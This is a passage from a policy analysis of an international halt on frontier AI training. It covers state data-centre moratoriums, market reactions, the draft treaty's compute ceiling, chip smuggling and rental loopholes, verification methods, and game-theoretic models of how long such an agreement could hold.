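### New York and Texas stop approving data centres

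State governments went further than Washington, though mostly for other reasons. In July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that the industry's supporters feared it would encourage Democrats elsewhere to do the same.

Texas, which has more planned data centre capacity than any other state, followed under a Republican governor, Greg Abbott. In August the state's grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving connections for large new data centres until it had completed an audit. In September the environmental regulator stopped issuing permits for data centres. It resumed issuing them on 17 November at Abbott's request, two weeks after he lost his bid for re-election, but the pause on grid approvals continued. The audit was due by 10 December, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About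 To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026).

The elections on 3 November made more pauses likely. Stock and Thornton (2026), in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting*, report that the winners in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Michigan and New Mexico had promised to stop or pause construction, while those in New York and Oregon had promised to extend existing pauses. They also report that voters had approved, or seemed about to approve, 46 local ballot measures against data centres, including at least 17 outright bans on large sites. The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026) counts at least 41 measures in ten states, but also reports that nearly every proposed moratorium passed.

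None of these limits stops training on chips already installed, but a long freeze could slow it indirectly. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips and uses half of them to serve customers. If customers' use grows by 50 per cent, the laboratory needs another 25,000 chips to serve them, and if no new data centre opens, it must take those chips from training or turn customers away. With demand growing fast, it might well choose to serve the customers, though no rule would require it to.

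### How much capacity the pauses threaten

The most quoted figure after the election came from Cleanview, a company that tracks data-centre projects. It found that nine states with 41 per cent of America's planned data-centre capacity had a governor or governor-elect who had imposed or promised a pause. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, puts the nine states' total at 158.6 gigawatts, of which Texas has 88.4. Without Texas, the share would be about 18 per cent.

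Since many announced projects may never open anyway, the threatened share says little about how much capacity will arrive late. Other estimates start from the capacity that analysts actually expect:

| Source | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas | 158.6 gigawatts, 41% | Announced capacity in the nine states |
| UBS | About 30% of additions in 2028 | Expected capacity that pauses could put at risk |
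| Rystad Energy | About 3 gigawatts | Expected capacity that a new Texas pause until September 2027 would delay |

Rystad Energy, a research firm, expects only 121 of the 300 gigawatts announced for 2027 to 2030 to open by 2030, and 3 gigawatts is 2.5 per cent of those 121. If the pauses lasted a year longer, they would delay more than 10 gigawatts, and the country would have about 170 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 177. Slow construction is a bigger problem, since it already delays nearly a third of the capacity expected for 2027 and 2028 beyond its planned year.

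Most of the promised pauses would also end once new rules were in place. In Ohio the governor-elect, Amy Acton, wants a moratorium until data centres meet conditions such as using union labour, paying all their utility costs and supplying their own energy. In Texas the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, wants a pause from 19 January until the legislature passes protections for residents. Republicans still control the state senate, so the two parties will have to agree on the protections. Thomas adds that the pledges concern new construction, so the 56.7 gigawatts already being built across the country are less exposed.

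Voters worried more about electricity bills than about losing control of AI, which limits what these victories mean for a halt. A governor who gets data centres to pay for their own power lines may be content to approve them. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) finds from preliminary results that 35 per cent of the governors elected in November support bans or moratoriums, while 59 per cent prefer regulation or conditions. A national limit is even less likely, because Trump can veto it.

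### Investors feared building limits more than the calls for a slowdown

Investors reacted much more strongly to the election than they had to the September essay. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 per cent, Nvidia 9 per cent and AMD 17 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). CoreWeave was down 12 per cent and Nebius 15.2 per cent during the day.

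Hyperscalers' shares had risen the day before, again because investors hoped slower construction would reduce the companies' spending, but now they fell too. *Nasdaq 100 eyes $1.8tn loss as Democratic win sparks AI delay fears* (2026) reports that Amazon fell 2.5 per cent during the day, Microsoft 2 per cent and Alphabet 1.4 per cent. The gain from lower expected spending seems to disappear when investors fear for AI growth as a whole.

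The comparison fits the earlier estimate that a ban on new data centres could cost Nvidia more than a halt on training would. It cannot prove that estimate, because the autumn's financing troubles had already unsettled the market, and because elected governors with a promise to keep were more credible than executives calling for a slowdown that nobody had agreed to. Investors may also have overreacted, since Rystad Energy did not publish its estimate that the delay would be small until more than two weeks later, after Texas had resumed its permits.

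Suppliers and developers adapted to some of the limits instead of fighting them all. By early November, Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some Nebius, IREN and Nscale projects. In Texas, Rystad Energy expects some developers to apply early for the stormwater permits that let them clear land, so they can start before Hinojosa takes office. That could halve the capacity delayed by a new pause, from 3 gigawatts to 1.5. Developers would probably rush in the same way if governments announced a halt on training months in advance.

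The longest-lasting change may be the financial terms of a grid connection. Virginia will require data centres that sign contracts from January to commit for 14 years and provide collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a 1-gigawatt site. Such rules already cover states with more than half of planned capacity, and Rystad Energy expects them to discourage mainly speculative projects. The remaining projects take on another long-term bill, so a neocloud that has promised a utility 14 years of payments would have even more reason to oppose a halt that left its machines idle.

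## How could a supplier or state break a halt, and would it be seen?

No country has signed an agreement to halt training, so there are no violations to examine. But a detailed draft agreement exists, and for several years AI chips have reached buyers whom American law forbids to have them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out the draft, which is the treaty with the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, article by article. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to prevent the creation of AI much smarter than people.

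### What the draft treaty would forbid

The treaty would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to show its code and data to an international technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run before it began. Smaller runs would need no permission. The treaty would separately cap further training of finished models, including those that exist today, at 10^23 FLOP. A site with 100,000 H100s can do that much computation in about 42 minutes, so laboratories could not get round the ban by giving their current models months of reinforcement learning.

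The treaty would also require each country, within 120 days, to place every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared site that inspectors can visit. Large data centres could stay where they are under the same owners, but small clusters might have to move. Each country would update its list of chips every 90 days, announce any movement of chips 14 days ahead, and count broken chips as working until inspectors had watched them being destroyed.

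Factories could keep making AI chips only if inspectors could track each one from the production line to a declared site. Taiwan makes most of these chips. It is not a member of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits international nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. Members of the AI treaty would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. Members could keep using their own chips for inference as long as inspectors could confirm that the chips were used for nothing else.

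The limit is 16 chips because that many H100s would take about five years to reach the ceiling, while 1,000 would take 29 days. Scher and colleagues calculate two years for 16 chips because they assume a faster, less precise number format and chips running at 50 per cent of their maximum speed instead of 40.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time on the faster assumptions | How hard the site is to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
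|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | The treaty allows it without monitoring |
| 100 | 10 months | 4 months | Possibly quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Easy |

Clusters of a few hundred chips could cross the ceiling within months, and intelligence agencies might never find them. But a run that crosses the ceiling is still far from the frontier. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need about 37 years to match the compute used for Grok 3, and one with 10,000 would need almost four. The low ceiling therefore gives the treaty a margin of safety, because small violators would break the rules long before they built a model more capable than existing ones. Better algorithms would reduce that margin every year, which is why the draft also restricts research into them.

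### Five ways to defect

Each link in the supply chain has its own opportunity to break such a treaty.

| Link | Likely defection | Gain | Sign it would leave | Who could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Makes AI chips that it does not report | Sales from lines that would otherwise stand idle | Reported output too low for the wafers and memory used | Inspectors at the factory |
| Chip designer | Sells to buyers without checking where the chips will go | Revenue, and a use for unsold stock | Chips missing from the declared site; payments that do not fit the buyer | Customs officers, export investigators, banks |
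| Cloud company | Rents out idle chips for a forbidden run | Rent to cover its debts | Chip time that no declared job explains | Inspectors at the site, the company's own staff |
| Host state | Leaves chips off its register, or protects a company that trains in secret | A lead over its rivals | Sales records that do not match the register; a refused inspection | Foreign intelligence agencies, whistleblowers |
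| Military | Trains at a site closed to inspectors | Better weapons or cyber operations | New power lines and cooling; AI researchers who vanish from public work | Foreign intelligence agencies, whistleblowers |

A government that wanted the treaty to work could probably catch a factory, chip designer or cloud company that broke it, because it can demand records, question staff and search buildings. When the government itself is cheating, those powers work against the treaty, and the officials who should correct a false register would instead give it to foreign inspectors.

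For that case the draft provides challenge inspections, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the treaty's Executive Council must approve each inspection unanimously, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own soil. A refusal would still raise suspicion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that has not yet been peer reviewed, notes that nuclear non-proliferation rules treat a refusal to cooperate as a presumed violation, and that an AI agreement could do the same.

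Punishment has the same weakness. Members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could then disrupt the forbidden project. This would be a serious threat to a small country, but if China or the United States caught the other cheating, the injured side could do little except leave the treaty or risk a conflict with a nuclear power.

### Smuggled chips

American export controls offer the best available evidence on how well governments can track AI chips. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s in one place, they could repeat the Grok 3 training run in about three months. The uncertainty matters as much as the middle estimate, because treaty inspectors could not work with a chip register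 that might be wrong by several hundred thousand.

On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China, using false paperwork and routing them through third countries. Lui has not been convicted.

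The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that the indictment relies on ordinary business records. One purchase order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million. A packing list recorded their shipment to Kuala Lumpur, and an alleged accomplice soon emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China. At that price, with eight chips per server, $300 million would buy roughly 8,500 H100s. In about ten weeks, that many H100s could match the compute used to train GPT-4, though some of the servers held an older chip.

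Those records led to an arrest only about two years after the alleged shipments, which took place in 2023 and 2024. An export investigator can accept that delay, because prison may still deter the next smuggler. Under a halt, however, the forbidden model would have existed for most of those two years.

Larger companies may also be involved. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that in March prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with illegally diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China, and that he pleaded not guilty. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an alleged plan to send chips through Thailand. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that in September Taiwanese prosecutors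 indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia's B300, a far newer chip than the H100.

Prosecutions show where the controls are weak, but not what share of smuggling the authorities catch, because they cover only the schemes that failed. In Lui's case, the first sale was to a lawful destination, since chips of this kind need no American licence for Malaysia or Singapore, and nobody routinely checked whether they stayed there. The draft treaty would address this by tracking each chip until it is installed and counting it again afterwards. A chip that had been moved on would be found missing from its declared site within weeks.

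### Chips for rent abroad

A company that can rent chips does not need to smuggle them. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment in May, describes how Chinese companies have used restricted Nvidia chips in data centres in other countries. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips from a Japanese cloud company. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on chips in South-East Asia.

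All of this was legal. American law at the time controlled where chips were sent, but renting their computing power remotely did not count as an export, even when the chips were in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would change the definition of an export and require cloud providers to check who their customers are.

Tan doubts that a single renter of INF Tech's size matters much, since training a new frontier model takes many times more chips, but one would matter under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. A B200 has roughly the computing power of 2.3 H100s, so 2,300 similar chips could reach the ceiling in about six days, and Tencent's 15,000 could reach it in less than one day.

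A halt would therefore need to control the use of chips as well as their ownership. The draft treaty does this in member countries, where inspectors would monitor every large cluster, whoever rented it. Countries outside the treaty that already had chips would remain a gap. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in third countries because American agencies can collect less information there, and a laboratory trying to finish a forbidden training run would have the same reason to rent abroad.

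### Which checks exist today

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must confirm that declared chips are being used as their owners say, and make sure that nobody has a large undeclared collection. Some of the available methods are much closer to ready than others.

| Check | What it would establish | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Where every chip ought to be | Proposed; sales and export records cover part of it |
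| Physical inspection | Whether the chips are there | Possible now, with access |
| Location signal from the chip | Whether a chip has moved | Early version; Nvidia has optional software |
| Power and network measurements | How hard the chips are working | Meters exist; reliable interpretation does not |
| Repeating a sample of declared jobs | Whether the owner's records are true | Proposed |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That they cannot easily train together | Proposed; close to existing technology |
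| Reports from clouds | Who rents how much computing | Billing records exist; reporting is mostly a proposal |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whether staff know of hidden work | Could start quickly |

Physical inspection is the most dependable of these ways to detect a breach for now. Inspectors can count the chips, seal the racks and install cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. The obstacle is political, since governments and companies would have to let foreigners into their most valuable buildings.

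A location signal would need fewer visits. Servers at known places send the chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip signs its answer with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting that key the main security problem, because a stolen key would make the location worthless as evidence. Nvidia's software helps an honest owner find missing chips, but it was not built to withstand a state-backed owner. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip features able to withstand such an owner would take two to five years.

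Inspectors need to know what chips are doing as well as where they are. One way to find out is to have the owner declare every job and inspectors check the declarations. The chip time left unexplained has to be too little for a forbidden run. A site with 10,000 H100s has 300,000 chip-days in a month, and a run of 10^24 FLOP needs only 29,000 of them, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90 per cent of the site's chip time. At a site with 100,000 H100s, which would be easier to find, they would have to account for more than 99 per cent.

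Inspectors could test the declarations by repeating a sample of the jobs and comparing the results. They would need a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak the code and data, and none exists. Power readings are easier to collect, but chips draw a lot of power in both training and inference. Scher and Thiergart expect it would be difficult to tell the two apart this way if the owner wanted to deceive inspectors.

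They are more hopeful about slowing the connections between groups of chips. During training, chips must keep exchanging adjustments to the model, which come to about 200 gigabytes for 100 billion parameters at two bytes each. A written answer to a user takes only a few kilobytes. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but limit the group to a slow connection with everything else. The group could still serve customers but would be of little use in a large training run. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to read anyone's code.

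Another proposal is to attach to each AI chip a secure processor that records the chip's work or controls which other chips it can reach. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) go further in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, proposing a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine chips that stop after a set number of operations, or need a licence to keep running, with a worldwide chip register, customer checks and production limits. They acknowledge that not all of this is ready, especially the hardware changes. So nobody could yet use such a button to stop the world's training runs, and whoever controlled one would have enormous power over everyone else's computing. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve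 any use of a check that can also switch chips off.

In the first years of a halt, people may be a better source of evidence of violations than machines. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chip, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, which depend on staff. Baker's team expects determined states to get past the technical layers until research has progressed a good deal, but governments could set up the other three with little preparation.

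Whether foreign intelligence agencies or whistleblowers would expose a secret project depends on how many people it needs and how loyal they are. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Foreign agencies could plausibly notice if many of those critical staff disappeared from view. The draft treaty would also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. A project that used existing methods and a small, well-paid team would be much less likely to be discovered.

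Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The layers would cover any serious attempt to pass today's frontier, but not a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. The draft treaty therefore requires more precise checks than even the most thorough technical plan is designed to provide.

### Training in many places at once

Distributed training runs a single training job on chips at several sites. It used to be inefficient because the chips had to exchange adjustments to the model constantly over fast links. Researchers have since developed methods that let distant groups of chips exchange these adjustments less often. Laboratories have a legitimate reason to use such methods, since a single site may not have enough electricity.

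Inspectors would have to watch small sites too if developers can train one model across several data centres. A treaty could otherwise ignore a data centre with 5,000 chips, which would need more than seven years to match the compute used for Grok 3. Twenty such sites, with 100,000 chips between them, could match it in about four and a half months if they lost no efficiency. Scher and Thiergart expect that large runs would stay in a few big data centres while they were legal, but that secret runs would probably be spread out. Satellite images and electricity records would then be less useful, because no single site would stand out.

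This is why Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres. A register can cover 100,000 chips whether they are in one building or twenty. The draft treaty treats chips that work together on a job as one cluster wherever they are, and it would restrict research into training methods that work outside monitored sites. But the cluster rule helps only once the chips are registered. The main danger is chips smuggled before the treaty began, which distributed training makes easier to use.

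Spreading a run across sites also has drawbacks for the cheat. The chips spend more time waiting, each site needs staff and electricity, and each extra site adds people who might talk. The technique probably raises the number of chips a state could hide from around 10,000 to several times that, but nobody has tested this against a real inspection system.

### Asking suppliers to monitor their customers

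*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers can probably tell whether a job is large-scale training or inference, and how much computing it has used, from the billing data and basic technical readings they already have. It proposes that providers keep such records for regulators, verify who their customers are, and cut off customers who break the rules. To confirm finer details, such as the data in a training run, a provider would need access to the customer's code.

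President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers with banks, which must check their customers and report suspicious payments. The comparison is a good one, partly because it shows how reporting can fail when a business earns money from the customers it is supposed to report. TD Bank's American business pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after neglecting its checks for years. Most banks do report, because a government can examine their books and fine them or close them down.

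The conflict of interest is greater in AI than in banking because cloud providers have so few frontier customers. A bank loses little by giving up one suspicious client among millions, but Anthropic or OpenAI may account for a large part of a cloud provider's signed orders. Microsoft would harm its own investment by reporting OpenAI. Google trains frontier models itself, so it would have to report its own laboratory. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover computing that a company supplies to itself, but the company would still have a reason not to report itself.

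A cloud provider that inspects a customer's training closely enough to verify it may also learn how a rival builds its models. Anthropic would have good reason to refuse Google that access. Cloud providers are therefore suited to keeping simple records of who used how many chips and for how long, and outside inspectors should do anything that involves reading code.

Fines can deter some cloud providers from breaking a halt. Suppose a provider rents out H100s at $2 an hour. A secret run the size of GPT-4's would take 590,000 chip-days and earn the provider about $28 million. If the provider had a one in ten chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $280 million to make the rental unprofitable on average. Microsoft would not take that risk for $28 million. A neocloud about to default might, because a bankrupt company cannot pay the fine. Regulators would need to inspect indebted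 providers most often and hold their managers personally responsible.

Chip designers can see less of how their chips are used, and they have less reason to look. Nvidia is paid when it sells a chip, wherever the chip ends up, and after the sale it usually sees only what the buyer chooses to share. In response to Lui's arrest, it called smuggling "a losing proposition" and said that its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions, but it has resisted a legal requirement for location checks. Yet Baker and colleagues point out that if governments could verify how exported chips were used, they might no longer need to ban sales to whole countries, and American companies could sell more. The prospect of selling freely to China gives Nvidia a stronger reason to build reliable monitoring than any fine a regulator is likely to impose.

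## Does a halt become harder to hold as chips accumulate?

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let factories keep making AI chips, so the stock of chips would grow throughout the halt. Each year a country would need a smaller share of its chips to train a forbidden model.

Suppose a country has 1 million H100-equivalents and inspectors can account for 99 per cent of them. The other 10,000 would need 3.7 years to match the compute used to train Grok 3. If the stock doubles every six months, it reaches 16 million in two years. The 1 per cent that inspectors can't account for is then 160,000 chips, which could complete the same run in 12 weeks. To keep that number at 10,000, inspectors would have to account for about 99.94 per cent of the stock.

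### How fast the stock is growing

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months. Measurements suggest slightly slower growth. Bug.hr's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci* reports that the total capacity of chips from all the main designers has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which means doubling about every seven months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that performance doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, but for the largest single machines rather than the total stock. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projected that the total would grow 2.25-fold a year, doubling about every ten months.

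| Basis | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption by Gan | 6 months | 16 times | about 1,000 times |
| World stock since 2022, from Bug.hr | 7 months | 11 times | almost 400 times |
| Leading machines, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 9 months | 6 times | about 100 times |
| Forecast by AI 2027 | 10 months | 5 times | nearly 60 times |

Gan's assumed growth rate is a little high but reasonable for a year or two. It could hardly last for five. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026. A thousand times as many chips would need about 10,000 gigawatts at the same efficiency, roughly three times the average output of all the world's power stations. Chips will become more efficient, but probably not by enough to make this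 feasible.

Limits on chip production may slow the growth in AI chips sooner. In May, CNAS (2026) found that chip production was replacing electricity as the tightest limit on new AI computing. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt expect a shortage of skilled people to restrict manufacturing over the next decade, but still think a large expansion is plausible (*Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*).

### A leader, a follower and a secret advance

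Gan's model has two players, a leading government and a follower whose AI is six months behind. It starts in the future, when AI can do machine learning engineering by itself. At full speed, the leader would then need 18 months to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Instead, both governments stop capability research for 36 months and continue safety research, while their stocks of chips keep growing.

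If the follower cheats, it can advance through its own research and by learning from the leader, for example from published work. Gan calls the second route diffusion, and it slows as the follower catches up because there is less left to learn. For example, a follower six steps behind might at first close the gap by one step a month, with 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. When three steps remain, diffusion adds only 0.4 a month. The follower therefore needs about 12 months to close the gap, instead of the six it would need at its initial pace. Gan chose his inputs to give the same 12 months, a target he took from a forecasting group, not from measurements.

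As chips accumulate, a follower that cheats on the halt needs less time to catch up. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so 16 times as much compute makes research four times as fast. A follower that starts cheating on the first day catches up in 12 months, while one that starts at month 24 closes the same gap in 5.74 months. Comparing only the two countries' best AI models would not reveal this change, because the gap between them is the same at both dates.

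The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Gan's main example sets the restart time to zero.

### The price of deterring a cheat

Each government compares four outcomes. In Gan's example, an agreement that both sides keep is worth 2.5 to each, and a race is worth 1.0. Cheating is worth 3.2 if the other side does not discover it in time, and keeping the agreement while the other side cheats is worth 0.6. If the leader discovers the cheating in time, it restarts training and both are back in the race. A follower that faces a 32 per cent chance of discovery expects about 2.5 from cheating (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2), which is no better than keeping the agreement.

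Monitoring costs more when the window is shorter, because inspectors have to work faster to reach the same 32 per cent. Each government values an agreement at 1.5 more than a race, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Discoveries needed per month | Cost of monitoring to each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 0.86 |
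| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 1.80 |

The cost of monitoring passes 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but neither government would pay for them. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8. By then so little of the 36 months remains that the planned restart would come before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible even at the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, cooperation ends at month 10.9.

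A 32 per cent chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. To cut that chance to one in ten, inspectors would need a discovery rate of 0.19 a month from the first day. At Gan's prices this would cost each side about 5.2, more than three times the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. His dates are therefore too optimistic for people who fear that a single secret advance could be catastrophic. Even before those dates, an agreement is possible but not assured, because both governments might still race.

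### What the dates depend on

The dates are illustrations. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control, and he chose the monitoring cost too. The direction of the change is much safer than its timing. If both frontiers stay frozen, the follower does at least some research of its own and compute keeps growing, the catch-up time has to fall. The timing depends heavily on the inputs:

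| Change to the main example | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| None | month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | month 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every 3 months | month 10.9 |
| The leader's own secret advance also gets faster as compute grows | month 12.4 |
| The follower expects 45 per cent of control after a race, not half | month 10.8 |
| Diffusion supplies 41 per cent of the follower's early progress, not 81 | month 2.5 |

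Slower growth in compute would make a halt easier to hold. A simplified version of Gan's calculation gives about month 21 if compute doubles every seven months and about month 26 if it doubles every nine months.

The follower's weakness in computing matters more. The example fits China badly here because it assumes that the follower's own research goes only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's stock at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) relays an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States has 16 times as much training compute as China. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would do its own research at a quarter of the leader's speed. In the nearest case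 Gan calculates, where the follower works at 27 per cent of the leader's speed, cooperation ends at month 8.

The same estimate supports other parts of Gan's model. It puts the United States' lead at about 6.5 months, or about 13 if Chinese laboratories did not train on the outputs of American models. The institute, IFP, wants the government to tighten chip controls and help companies stop this copying. Either measure would lengthen the response window. In Gan's model, halving diffusion raises the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

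Gan must also assume that catching up with the leader is enough for the follower to win something important. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would restart from behind but still be first to build the AI that surpasses human scientists, at month 39.6. The follower would then gain from cheating only if it could use a temporary lead, for example in a cyberattack.

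A higher risk of catastrophe can make an agreement to halt harder to enforce. The agreement game puts the risk at 40 per cent if both countries race, but Gan's simulation elsewhere in the paper gives 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than restart, so the follower would have no reason to fear the leader's threat to restart. Safety research makes that threat believable after 6.1 months, and cooperation can then last only until month 10.4.

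### Plan A and its five-year pause

Some proposals need an agreement to last much longer. The best known is Plan A, a scenario in *AI 2040* by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Gan used. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation, not a prediction, in their introductory post, also titled *AI 2040*. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Without the deal, AI smarter than people in every way would have arrived in 2030.

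The pause is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example, but Plan A would also change his inputs. Making all AI research public should make secret work easier to notice and reduce the cost of monitoring. It would also let dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the frontier, and Gan finds that an agreement is harder to keep between near equals. On the first day, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up. Such a pair could not begin an agreement at Gan's original monitoring cost. They could at half that cost, but by his formula the agreement would end after about five months.

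Plan A includes a stronger penalty, "mutually assured compute destruction", which Fudenberg and Koh describe as the threat to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. In Gan's model, the worst a cheat faces is a return to the race. If being caught left the cheat with a payoff of 0 instead of 1.0, a 22 per cent chance of being caught would be enough to deter cheating. But the threat would only work if a government believed that its rival would attack, and an attack could start a war.

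A five-year pause is therefore possible, but it would need much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes, a stronger penalty or slower growth in compute, and probably more than one of these.

### Suppliers are missing from both models

Gan's earlier-discussed model has two governments as players. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing laboratories. In both, the stock of chips grows whatever the players do. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that pay nothing to develop AI, so no supplier earns money from them or loses an order when they pause.

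Gan's model probably overstates how fast chips would accumulate during a halt. If frontier training accounts for 20 to 60 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales, a halt would reduce orders, and factories would expand more slowly. Gan acknowledges that pacing can change investment and that his model leaves this out.

In another respect, the omission makes an agreement look too easy. Of the 1.5 that each government gains by cooperating, 0.6 is money it no longer spends on development. Much of that money would have gone to cloud companies and chip makers, which would ask their governments to count the loss. If a government counted it in full, its gain would fall to 0.9. By Gan's formula, the response window would then have to be about 27 months, but it is only 12 at the start. Counting half of the loss would still prevent an agreement. Counting that much is too pessimistic for most countries,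 because some of the suppliers are foreign and their workers and electricity have other uses. Even so, a government that gave modest weight to suppliers' losses could decide not to sign. Take-or-pay contracts would reduce the saving further in the first years, since the laboratories would still owe their rent.

Suppliers also affect the cost of monitoring. A chip designer would make inspections cheaper by building reliable location checks into its products, and more expensive by fighting such checks. In Gan's example, halving the monitoring cost adds almost 13 months to the agreement, and doubling it rules the agreement out.

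### What better algorithms would do

Better algorithms also make a halt harder to hold. Barnett cites estimates that they reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Training Grok 3 took 460 times as much compute as the draft treaty allows. A developer could train an equally capable model under the ceiling after about five and a half years at the low estimate, or 18 months at the high one.

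The estimate of a halving every eight months is close to the low end of that range. A halt should also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers could no longer test ideas in large training runs. Gan assumes the two governments stop capability research entirely, so his dates don't account for new algorithms. Any continued progress would make those dates earlier.

Barnett thinks a restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on AI research. Inspectors might interview researchers regularly, but researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate. Limits on people would also achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves. Existing models can become more capable without further training if their owners let them work longer on each problem, and the extra inference chips would make this easier.

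Barnett's paper lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to undo:

| Reversing it would be | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new AI methods and longer inference; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of autonomous models |
| Difficult | Loss of track of existing chips; loss of track of new chip production; better distributed training; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
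| Possible | Tampering with chip monitoring; influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

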